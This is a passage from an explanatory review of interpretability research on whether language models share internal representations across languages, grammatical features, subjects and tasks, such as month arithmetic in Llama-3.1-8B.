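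Zhang and Marin-Llobet did not find that the models use the language clock. Moving a vector from the clock's average for 1 to its average for 2 changed the probe's output, but had no consistent effect on whether the model predicted English or German next. The model's predictions did depend on the schedule of switches, so it must have tracked the schedule somehow, perhaps in other layers or along other directions.

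### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training tends to produce much less orderly representations. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing one thing disturbs others that ought to be independent. They contrast this with an ideal, the unified factored representation, in which each regularity occurs once and independent properties stay separate.

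One study examined small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. Plotting one neuron's activity across all pixels gives another picture, so a person can see how the network builds its output layer by layer.

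One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing parents from 15 pictures at a time. The software mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures, sometimes adding neurons, and after many generations this produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers but random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two outputs looked identical.

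In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network showed no such symmetry in any of its 12 layers before the output, and assembled the two sides from irregular patterns. Varying some individual weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. Varying weights in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any feature of a skull.

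The contrast between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues plotted the main combined directions in each layer and when they changed the weights along random directions. They ran these checks because the trained network might have had tidy features along directions that combine several neurons, as happens in superposition.

They suspect that the order of learning matters. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before any of them looked like a face, so later features could build on the symmetry, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start. The breeding algorithm alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because networks evolved towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing, were larger than the originals.

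The comparison is weaker evidence about language models than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They treat the picture as an analogue of everything a language model knows. But the network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so training did not reward it for inferring one side of the skull from the other. A language model constantly has to predict sentences it has never seen, and a general rule can help with those. Kumar and colleagues say that a network trained on very many skulls might discover symmetry, but they leave the question open.

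They also give examples from language models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals each time. Either separate mechanisms for adding stationery and animals or a single mechanism that sometimes receives a wrong number would explain this, and the answers alone can't distinguish the two. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but the skull example shows that correct output doesn't prove that a model's internal representations are well organized.

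### Where the two results conflict

The observations themselves are compatible, because Shai and colleagues measured where a network's vectors lie, while Kumar and colleagues mostly examined how a network's weights produce its output. A network could represent tense and language in perpendicular subspaces and still compute the tense through many unconnected mechanisms.

The two experiments also test different abilities. The five-process experiment tests whether a network keeps the hidden processes separate. All five contribute to every token, in every combination, so a network that confuses them consistently makes worse predictions. The skull experiment mainly tests whether a network detects that the two sides of the face have the same structure, since no single input contains both sides and the network can fit either one without learning the other.

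The two groups' predictions for large models do conflict. Shai and colleagues expect large models to be under extreme pressure to factor their representations into separate parts, because a model of limited width can't hold a joint representation of so many parts. Kumar and colleagues expect representations to stay fractured, especially where training data are sparse. Deciding between them requires experiments in which a network is trained on the same structure in several forms and could learn it either once or separately for each form.

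In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) duplicated a language model's vocabulary up to eight times, so that "apple" had a different token in each copy, and divided ordinary English text equally among the copies. Grammar, facts and style are the same in every copy, so a network could learn English once, plus a table that matches tokens across copies.

A network trained on several copies of English, each with its own vocabulary, mostly learned English over again for each copy. With eight copies, a network of 41.9 million weights needed five times as many training steps to predict text as well as it did with one. Final quality also fell as the number of copies rose, at six sizes from 1.1 million to nearly a billion weights. English was not affected this way when the second vocabulary carried random noise, which suggests that the harm comes from storing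 the same structure twice.

Better solutions exist, and gradient descent can preserve them. A network whose duplicate tokens started with identical vectors learned as fast as one with a single vocabulary, even though the vectors were free to drift apart. This illustrates the problem with the description-length argument, because a shorter code was available but small steps from an ordinary random start didn't reach it.

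Howe and Wingate then added translations, in which the same passage appears in one copy and then in another. The networks learned to translate almost perfectly, but their predictions of ordinary text did not improve for most numbers of copies, though they did with eight. In a network of 14.7 million weights, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered this threshold from eight copies to six. The direction agrees with the theory, since more copies mean more waste and a stronger penalty discourages waste more. But the theory also implies that sharing should be worthwhile with just two copies, because the only adjustment each copy needs is a list of matching tokens.

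### When two languages share a fact

Real languages overlap in ways that these copies do not. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, asked which properties of bilingual data lead a network to store a fact once. They trained transformers of about two million weights on invented people and their years and cities of birth and death. Each of the two artificial languages was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens. By default, the languages shared only the tokens for names, cities and years.

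Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. After training, the networks recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, including in new sentences. Accuracy on questions in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the data.

Blum and colleagues explain the range by two properties of language identity. Language identity is informative if it helps to predict the answer. For example, when most births in Bern appear in the first language, a network can improve its predictions by detecting the language before it has learned anything about the person. Language identity is extractable if the network can easily detect which language the input is in. They argue that if both hold, the network learns to separate the languages early and then stores the facts separately.

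The experiment varied informativeness by adding the same new facts to a data set in two ways. One version evened out how often each city and year occurred in the two languages, and the other exaggerated the existing differences. Transfer between languages was consistently worst in the exaggerated version. Evening out the frequencies improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages.

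The experiments varied extractability by changing how the text was split into tokens. If each token is a whole word, a single template word identifies the language. The network has to combine several tokens to identify it when they are individual lower-case letters. Putting one language in capitals lets a single letter identify the language and changes nothing else. With the share of facts stated in both languages held fixed, transfer was best when everything was in lower case. Using more templates also helped a great deal, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

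The internal vectors followed the same pattern. Blum and colleagues computed a unification score, which divides the similarity of a fact's vectors across languages by their similarity within one language. Across training runs, the score's correlation with transfer was 0.97. However, the runs differed in how many facts appeared in both languages, which affects both the score and transfer, so the manipulations of frequency and capital letters are better evidence about causes.

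The shared names matter too. Blum's networks always had the same token for a city, but the English "Germany" and the Chinese "德国" share no token. In four open language models with three to seven billion weights, the same researchers found that the more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent the models' answers in that language were with their English answers (average correlation 0.69). Related languages share more than tokens, so this result fits the researchers' account but doesn't confirm it.

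### The same question in larger models

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, took the question to models with 360 million and seven billion weights. Into ordinary training text they mixed 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. A model met each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then fitted

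accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

and reported 100 × β_B/β_A, the value of an exposure in the other language as a percentage of one in the same language. Small negative values are noise around zero.

| Training condition, 360 million weights | Value of an exposure in the other language |
|---|---|
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% |
| The same, with 20% of each token's vector tied to its twin's | 8.6% |
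| The same, with 50% tied | 82.7% |
| Twin vectors identical at the start, then free to drift | 78.6% |
| English and Arabic, ordinary training | 0.9% |
| Arabic with each word replaced by an English equivalent | 12.6% |
| The same, with the dictionary shuffled | 3.0% |
| Arabic spelled in Latin letters | −0.3% |

The two copies of English have the same statistics, so knowing which copy a text belongs to barely helps predict its content, but the network still kept the facts apart. Networks can therefore separate facts by language even when the language is barely informative about content, at least when the languages share no tokens. The shuffled dictionary and the Latin spelling show that shared tokens have little effect unless they also have shared meanings. The extractability account doesn't explain this by itself.

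Gaber and colleagues also compared the token vectors of the two English copies. The two sets had similar shapes, and a linear map could largely align them, but the tokens for the same word were not near each other. The model had learned the same structure twice without linking the two copies. Similar shape is therefore weak evidence that a model shares knowledge, even within a single network.

Increasing the model size to seven billion weights raised the score for English and Arabic only to 5.9%, and the score for two copies of English stayed near zero, at −1.5%. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that some knowledge does transfer between real languages. After the tested entities were removed from the Persian training text, the transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9%, against a floor of 26.0%. The two studies' scores measure different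 things, so they can't be compared directly, but both suggest limited transfer.

Making a model's representations of two languages more alike doesn't necessarily improve transfer between them. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion weights each on one or two languages and varied only the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. When German received a larger share of the vocabulary, the representations of English and German sentences with the same meaning became close at layer 10 instead of layer 13. They measured transfer by how much better a bilingual model predicted a language than a model trained on that language alone. Averaged over language pairs, transfer with each of the four kinds of tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the average for all four, both into and out of English. A better tokenizer did make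 the two languages share more of the neurons involved in recalling facts, so the closer alignment was more than superficial.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models of 1.4 billion weights in which translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. All four, including the one trained without pairs, represented the two languages similarly in their middle layers, and the amount of paired text made almost no difference by the end of training. Paired text had mattered a good deal in Blum's small networks, but those experiments tested particular facts, while Leino and Tiedemann compared whole sentences. Ordinary English and Finnish text also contains shared names and numbers that can link the languages, and even an untrained model gave translations more similar vectors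 than random pairs of sentences. The trained models scored well above the untrained one on canonical correlation, which measures matching patterns after a linear transformation, so training had added similarity beyond what those shared tokens provide.

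## Comparing languages inside one model

Leino and Tiedemann compared whole sentences, so their scores don't show which parts of a representation English and Finnish share, or whether a model uses those parts. Researchers can learn more by giving a trained model the same content in several languages and then comparing its internal states, or swapping parts of them.

Comparing a text with its translation is a cleaner test than comparing texts on two subjects. A paragraph about medicine and one about contract law differ in content, vocabulary and style, and any of these could cause a difference between their vectors. "The opposite of 'small' is" and its Chinese translation differ in script, words and word order but have the same meaning. Experimenters know the right answer in each language, so they can predict how the output should change when they swap one part of the model's internal state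 for another.

Languages are an easy case, however, because people translate a great deal of text from English into French, and a model can learn from the translations which passages match. Texts about atom bombs and texts about compost heaps are not matched in this way, so a model that uses one mechanism for two languages may still use separate mechanisms for two subjects.

### Swapping the parts of an antonym

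Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed the antonym prompt in English, French and Chinese. They built a copy of the model in which learned features replaced the feed-forward blocks, and tracked how each feature influenced later ones. In all three languages, features for smallness and features for requesting an opposite together activated features for largeness, while separate features determined the language of the answer.

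The researchers then changed one part at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with features from a prompt that asked for a synonym, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, it gave the word for "cold". When they replaced the language features, it gave the word for "large" in the new language. Each time, the other two parts kept working. For this prompt, then, the model relies on a concept and an operation that are shared between languages.

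The "small" prompt was simple and used a common word, so Lindsey and colleagues tested how far the sharing extended by running paragraphs on many topics through the model in the same three languages. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. In the middle layers, translations overlapped much more than unrelated paragraphs did, while features near the start and end of the network were mostly specific to one language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

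### A shared middle between language-specific ends

A network's first and last layers must depend on the language to some extent. The early layers assemble tokens into words, and "petit" and "小" are made of different tokens. The last layers have to give high probability to a word in the right language. The task doesn't require the middle layers to represent different languages in similar ways, so it is informative that they do.

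Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, without using any learned features. They paired each English sentence, such as "We must carefully observe the rules", with an English paraphrase and translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. If a layer represents meaning, original sentences that are close neighbours should have paraphrases that are also close neighbours. This agreement was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer.

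For each sentence, the researchers averaged the vectors of the six translations to get a vector T, and removed its direction from the English sentence's vector X:

X − (X·T / |T|²) T.

They did the same to the paraphrase. The neighbours of the originals and those of the paraphrases then agreed much less, mainly in the central layers. Removing the T of an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect. Much of what two English versions of a sentence share is therefore also shared by its translations into six other languages.

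Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether the model separates meaning from syntax. They computed a syntax direction by averaging the representations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". Removing the meaning direction hardly changed the similarity between sentences with matching syntax, but removing the syntax direction had a stronger effect on the similarity between sentences with matching meaning. By this test, the model separates the two only partly. Two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, gave broadly the same results, although in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

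Companies trained all these models on whatever text they had collected, so comparing them provides little evidence about what causes the shared representations in the middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs*, trained a series of models on different mixtures of languages. These models also used shared features for several languages and converted them into a particular language in the later layers. Part of that conversion depended on a small set of frequently active features in the final layers, which used information from the first layers about which language it was. By changing these features, the researchers could suppress one language in the output and substitute another. A model trained without English developed the same kind of shared space, so the space doesn't depend on English.

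### Grammatical features

Most languages have a close equivalent of "small", but they divide up grammar differently, which makes grammar a harder test. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for shared grammatical features in two models with eight billion weights each. More than 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages.

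For each language, Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to detect properties such as plural number, past tense and feminine gender from the model's middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how much each dictionary entry contributed to each probe's output. They then compared the 32 most influential entries for the same property in different languages. The overlap, measured as the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on either, reached 50% for some properties, which means that about 21 of the 32 entries were the same. One entry was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

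In Llama, deleting every entry that was influential in at least two languages reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which is close to chance. Deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those entries reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore depended mostly on a small set of entries that were influential in many languages.

The dictionary may make this sharing look greater than it is. It was trained on mostly English text, so Turkish sentences had to be represented with entries that are useful for English, and there may have been no entry for a feature peculiar to Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the dictionary reconstructed other languages well, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

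Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the entries affect the model's output by raising single entries while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They fed each translation back into the model to check whether, for example, a present-tense sentence had come out in the past tense. Raising one entry was often enough to make the change, though for some properties it often wasn't, and other grammatical properties rarely changed with it. The researchers had to tune the strength for each language and property, often beyond any value that occurs naturally, and some outputs were nonsense. The entries can clearly control grammar in several languages, but the model may not normally use them quite this way.

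Different properties shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual entries. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%. French "il" marks both at once, so some of this overlap comes from the languages themselves.

Sharing everything between languages would also be a mistake. The word for "moon" is feminine in French and masculine in German. A model can use one gender feature to make articles and adjectives agree with nouns in both languages, but it has to store the genders of many nouns separately for each language.

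### Verbs that agree and verbs that don't

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for both differences and overlap between languages. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, with 29 languages and models from five families. Twenty-four of the languages change the verb to match the subject, as Spanish does with "hablo" (I speak), "hablas" (you speak) and "habla" (she speaks). Four do not, as in Swedish, which uses "talar" for all three. English is in between because it adds an ending only in "she speaks".

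Each prompt asked for the conjugation of a verb in the present tense and gave the subject and the start of the verb, leaving the model to supply the ending. To find out where the model gets the information about the subject, Gidi and colleagues examined its attention heads. An attention block contains several heads, each of which brings information from some earlier positions to the current one. The researchers ran the prompt for "I" but copied in the output of one head from a run with "you". They measured

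recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_I) / (Δ_you − Δ_I),

where Δ is the model's score for the "you" ending minus its score for the "I" ending. A head that restored the whole difference by itself would score 1, and an irrelevant head would score 0. Repeating this for every head gives a map of the heads that matter, and the researchers correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

The maps of languages with verb endings resembled one another in every model family, including maps of languages that are not closely related. Swedish and the other languages without endings use the same verb form for every subject, so the researchers needed a broader measure for them, the increase in the correct word's score. By this measure, languages with endings resembled one another much more than they resembled languages without them. English moved closer to the languages with endings in exactly the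 contexts where its verb needs one, as in "speaks".

The contrast with Swedish is weaker evidence than it looks. When "talar" is correct both before and after the swap, a head has little to restore, so the Swedish map may consist largely of small, haphazard effects. Two such maps would differ even if the model used the same heads to track the subject. This problem does not affect the resemblance among the 24 languages with endings.

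Gidi and colleagues also measured how the important heads distributed their attention. In languages with endings, about 29% of it went to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages without. Heads that were important in two languages had very similar attention profiles in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. But a profile has only three entries (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" receives more than two thirds of the attention in both groups. Even the two groups' average profiles, which the researchers treat as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The attention profiles are therefore weaker evidence of sharing than the location of the heads.

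The study covers only attention heads and only prompts that the model completed correctly. A request to conjugate a verb may also activate something like a grammar table, which the model might not use in ordinary sentences.

### Does the middle lean towards English?

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, was the first widely cited work on this question. They applied the final output layer of Llama 2 models to vectors from earlier layers, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When a model translated a French word into Chinese, the middle layers often gave the English word, and the Chinese word replaced it only near the last layer.

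According to Brinkmann and colleagues, Wendler and colleagues concluded that models trained mostly on English data work in a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages. This is more cautious than concluding that the model translates everything into English, works on it there and translates the result back.

The method can't easily distinguish between these two accounts. An output layer can only compare a vector with the tokens in its vocabulary, so even a language-neutral concept of a flower will be decoded as some word. In a model trained mostly on English, that word is likely to be "flower".

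Later results count against the literal version. Harrasse and colleagues found a shared space in a model without English. Acevedo and colleagues used an average of six other languages to remove much of the meaning common to two English sentences. Brinkmann and colleagues found about as much overlap between languages in Llama, which was trained mostly on English text, as in Aya, which was designed to be multilingual. They also cite Dumas and colleagues, who transferred a concept such as "car" from one language to another.

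The middle layers may still favour English. The vectors of the six translations could all be biased towards it, in which case their average would be too. Lindsey and colleagues found that English has a special position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English word "large" than to its French and Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional features that help produce specific words in each language. English is something like the default output, which the model overrides when it answers in another language. This would also explain why decoding the middle layers early often gives an English word.

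A model could also favor English more strongly if its concepts themselves followed English categories. Spanish has one everyday word, "dedo", for both fingers and toes. A model with language-neutral middle layers could represent "dedo" without specifying which is meant, whereas a model whose concepts follow English would have to represent it as "finger", "toe" or a mixture of the two. Brinkmann and colleagues think some bias of this kind is likely in models trained mainly on English. The antonym experiment can't detect it because large is the opposite of small in English, French and Chinese. Tests would have to use words and constructions whose meanings don't match across the languages.

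### Facts that stay in one language

The invented facts that Gaber and colleagues mixed into training text hardly carried over from one language to the other. We might expect more to carry over if a model has one concept of Germany, for example, and can use it to answer a question equally well in English and in Chinese.

A model may answer consistently in two languages because it learned the same fact separately in each. For example, it may have read that Berlin is the capital of Germany thousands of times in both. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2025), Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues tested whether languages share stored facts by using methods for editing them. If two languages rely on one stored fact, changing it through one language should also change the answer in the other. They found that models can answer consistently in two languages without sharing the fact, especially when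 the languages use different scripts.

A model can share grammar and concepts across languages and still recall some facts in only one of them. Plural subjects occur in nearly every paragraph in many languages, so training offers many chances to build a common mechanism for them, whereas an obscure company may appear a few times in one language and never in another. A model may also look up facts using the particular tokens of a name, before its representations of the two languages have converged. In that case, "Germany" and "德国" could lead to the same concept in the middle layers but retrieve different facts.

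### Similar features that don't interchange

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether features that two languages share can stand in for each other during reasoning. They gave five models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the models wrote out their reasoning. For each model, they kept only the problems it had solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

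Researchers trained sparse autoencoders that describe each vector with 128 active entries, then compared two languages at points the same number of tokens before the end of the reasoning. They counted the entries active in both languages, replaced the strengths of those entries in one language with their strengths in the other, and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. If the entries mean the same thing in both languages, the change should be small.

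They also trained a second kind of dictionary, the geometry-invariant sparse autoencoder (GI-SAE). Its training objective adds a term that rewards similar active entries for two vectors from the same problem, in any language, and penalises similarity between different problems. This training does not change the language model.

| Model | Entries active in both languages, ordinary dictionary | Same, GI-SAE | Layers where GI-SAE made swaps less disruptive, per shared entry |
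|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

The GI-SAE increased the similarity between languages, by a standard measure of representational similarity, at nearly every layer of every model. The swaps became less disruptive in the Qwen models but more disruptive at every layer in Gemma. In Llama, the similarity score rose the most, by up to 0.67, yet swaps in most of the middle layers did more damage than before. Relying on similarity scores alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about three of the five models.

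Gemma's high figures for sharing are also misleading. Swapping in values from a different mathematics problem disturbed the model about as little as swapping in values from the same problem in another language. Most of its shared entries therefore can't depend much on the particular problem. Even with the ordinary dictionary, swaps in Gemma changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer.

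The measure of disruption also needs care, because Bogdanov and Huang divide the total change by the number of entries swapped. In the smaller Qwen model, total disruption was roughly the same at the first layer they tested (0.62) and the last (0.68), while the number of entries swapped rose from about 15 to about 80. The fall in disruption per entry, from 0.042 to 0.0085, therefore doesn't by itself show that the entries became more interchangeable.

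A failed swap doesn't prove that the languages use separate mechanisms. The German and Chinese texts may be at different steps of the solution twenty tokens before the end. An entry could also stand for the same concept in both languages but be consistently stronger in one, so copying its strength would carry over some information about the language. In most of the control tests, values from the same problem in another language did less damage than shuffled values or values from a different problem, so at least some shared entries carry common content.

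The shared features may carry something less interesting than arithmetic, though. The most consistently shared ones marked the ends of sentences, the steps of the argument and the verb that introduces the answer. This also helps explain why Llama's 4–6% overlap doesn't contradict the 50% that Brinkmann and colleagues found in another Llama model. They compared the features that mattered most for one grammatical property over whole sentences, while Bogdanov and Huang compared all the features active at one point in two separately written solutions.

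### Predicting brain activity in an unseen language

Some neuroscientists have used the shared space of multilingual models to study whether human brains have one too. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) is an early account of the largest such study. *Nature Neuroscience* published the full paper, *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, in November 2026.

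In one study, volunteers listened to a short passage in their native language while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers ran the passages through 20 multilingual language models and fitted a linear formula that predicts activity in the brain's language network from a model's vectors. They first fitted the formula to 11 languages and tested it on a twelfth. In a second test, they fitted it to existing recordings, including some of people reading English sentences, and tested it on new recordings from speakers of nine other languages. The formula predicted activity better than chance in both tests, even across language families. Word length and word frequency did not explain the result, and the researchers found no evidence that similar syntax or sounds did, so they attribute it to meaning.

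The effect is modest. Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026), a summary that takes its figures from the preprint, reports an average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity of about 0.23 within a language and about 0.22 for a language not used to fit the formula. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation. The study had only two or three participants per language.

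In *Open reviews*, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2025) found the 2025 preprint compelling overall but raised several problems. The researchers located each person's language network with an English test, which could favour regions that respond to several languages. They excluded participants whose responses did not correlate positively with those of others who heard the same language. They also seem to have fitted the cross-language formula to more data, from more people, than the within-language one. The similar values of 0.23 and 0.22 therefore don't show that almost everything the models predict is common to all languages.

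Other studies find both common and language-specific structure in the brain. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025), speakers of English, Chinese and French listened to the same story, and formulas fitted to brain activity in speakers of one language predicted activity in speakers of another. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that English–Chinese bilinguals represent meaning in largely the same way in both languages, with finer differences that depend on which language they are reading.

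The formula works in a new language only if both the language model and listeners' brains represent similar meanings similarly across languages, so the study is evidence of shared structure in both. It also compares the models with measurements from outside their training text, although these measure how people process language, not whether their beliefs are true.

Transfer was best for the language models that place translations closest together. This is partly mathematical, because a linear formula fitted to Hindi vectors can't work on Korean ones if the model puts the two languages in unrelated places. De Varda and colleagues read the representations without changing them, so it remains open whether the models use the shared part of their vectors.

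## Tracing mechanisms across subjects and tasks

A model may represent English and French similarly in its middle layers but still represent medicine and law differently. Del (2024), in *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Representational Patterns Across Transformer-Based Models*, reported that representations of different languages converged towards the middle layers in several kinds of transformer, as in the models already described, while representations of sentences on different subjects stayed distinct or moved further apart.

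Del ran sentences and their translations through each model, averaged the token vectors in each sentence, and correlated each coordinate's values on the English sentences with its values on the translations. In mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models that learn by filling in missing words, the average correlation was low in the first layers and reached about 0.7 in deeper ones. XGLM models, which predict the next word, showed a similar pattern at sizes from 564 million to 7.5 billion weights. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern across 35 languages in newer models, though languages with little training text were poorly aligned.

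To compare subjects, Del used translation models trained on parliamentary speeches, medical texts, subtitles and legal documents. The models received no labels showing which collection a sentence came from, but plots of the sentence vectors showed four groups, which became clearer after the first layer. XLM-R also grouped sentences by subject, though a clustering algorithm put only the subtitles in their own cluster.

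These two comparisons aren't equivalent, because translations share a meaning, unlike texts on different subjects. Texts can also form separate clusters even when much of their representation is shared. Suppose one coordinate marks the subject, with +5 for medicine and −5 for law, while a hundred others vary by about 1 and have the same function in both subjects. A clustering algorithm would split the sentences into medicine and law even though 100 of the 101 coordinates are shared.

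Zhao (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization*, looked for specialist behaviour inside a general model. Zhao trained a generalist on 10,000 Amazon reviews from each of five product categories, and a specialist on each category alone, then scored their similarity by how well a linear map could match the generalist's main directions to the specialist's. As the models grew to 110 million weights, the similarity of their final-layer vectors rose from 0.55 to 0.66 for words peculiar to book reviews, such as "appendix", but fell from 0.59 to 0.37 for words common to all five categories. In the embedding layer, the lookup table at the start of the network, similarity rose for both kinds of word.

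Zhao concludes that generalists with enough capacity divide their representations into specialised subspaces. A simpler explanation for the book words is that the generalist and the specialist learned them from nearly the same sentences, since by Zhao's definition these words appear in at most ten reviews from the other four categories. The two models could therefore end up with similar vectors even if the generalist had no separate subspace for books. The largest of these models is also about one-seventieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B, which is itself fairly small by current standards.

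To learn whether a model uses the same mechanism in two subjects, researchers have to find the part of the model that does a job in one subject and check whether it does the same job in the other.

### Six months after August

Suppose we ask a model which month comes six months after August. Word statistics arrange the months in a circle, so the model could go halfway round from August to February. Small transformers trained on clock-style arithmetic use a circular method like this. The model could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, uses this second method.

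The test questions covered months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, as well as plain sums with numbers up to 100. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Most errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December".

The researchers first looked for the place where the model combines the starting month with the number of months to add. They searched for a few directions that carry one piece of information, so that replacing only that part of a vector would change the answer in a predictable way. If h is a vector from one prompt, h′ is a vector from another, and the columns of R are the directions, the altered vector is

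h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h).

For example, they could take the prompt "two months after April" and copy in the starting month from "six months after October". If the directions are right, the model answers "December", two months after October.

These swaps worked more than 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours when made at the last position of the prompt, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after the block, swaps of the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swaps of the answer began to work. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Plain sums followed the same pattern less cleanly, although the researchers had fitted the directions separately for each task.

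The model represents the months as a circle, but it doesn't appear to use the circle for this step. Probes found the circle at the word "August" throughout the network, but at the last position, where the model combines the inputs, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25.

The best evidence for addition comes from swapping states between tasks. When the researchers copied a state from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without a swap. When they copied a state from "six months after August" into a sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers with the extra hundred, and never named a month. The researchers suggest that the extra hundred appears because month questions never require the hundreds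 place.

On a circle of twelve months, 3 and 15 both mean March. But when the researchers copied states from month questions into sums, a total of 3 produced a different number than a total of 15. So at layer 18, the model has a total but hasn't yet converted it into a month.

The swaps also help explain the model's mistakes. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the researchers copied states from month questions it had answered incorrectly into sums, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to find the month. A model can therefore do worse in one subject than another while using the same mechanism for both, as GPT-3 may have done when it succeeded at adding pencils but failed at adding chickens.

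### How 28 neurons add

At layer 18, the model represents a total by its position on several circles at once. The circles have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and a number's position on each is its remainder after division by the number of steps. The model can add on each circle separately. For August plus six, four of the circles narrow down the answer as follows:

| Steps in the circle | Position of 8 | Position of 6 | Position of the total | Numbers from 1 to 20 at that position |
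|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

These circles suit base-ten numbers, and none of them matches a twelve-month year or a seven-day week. To check that the model uses them for months, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles only on plain sums, then used the probes to change the totals in the other tasks. Changing the total from 7 to 6 in "four months after March", for example, should change "July" to "June". These changes generally worked, but the researchers had to make the features ten times as strong as normal, so later layers probably also use other information.

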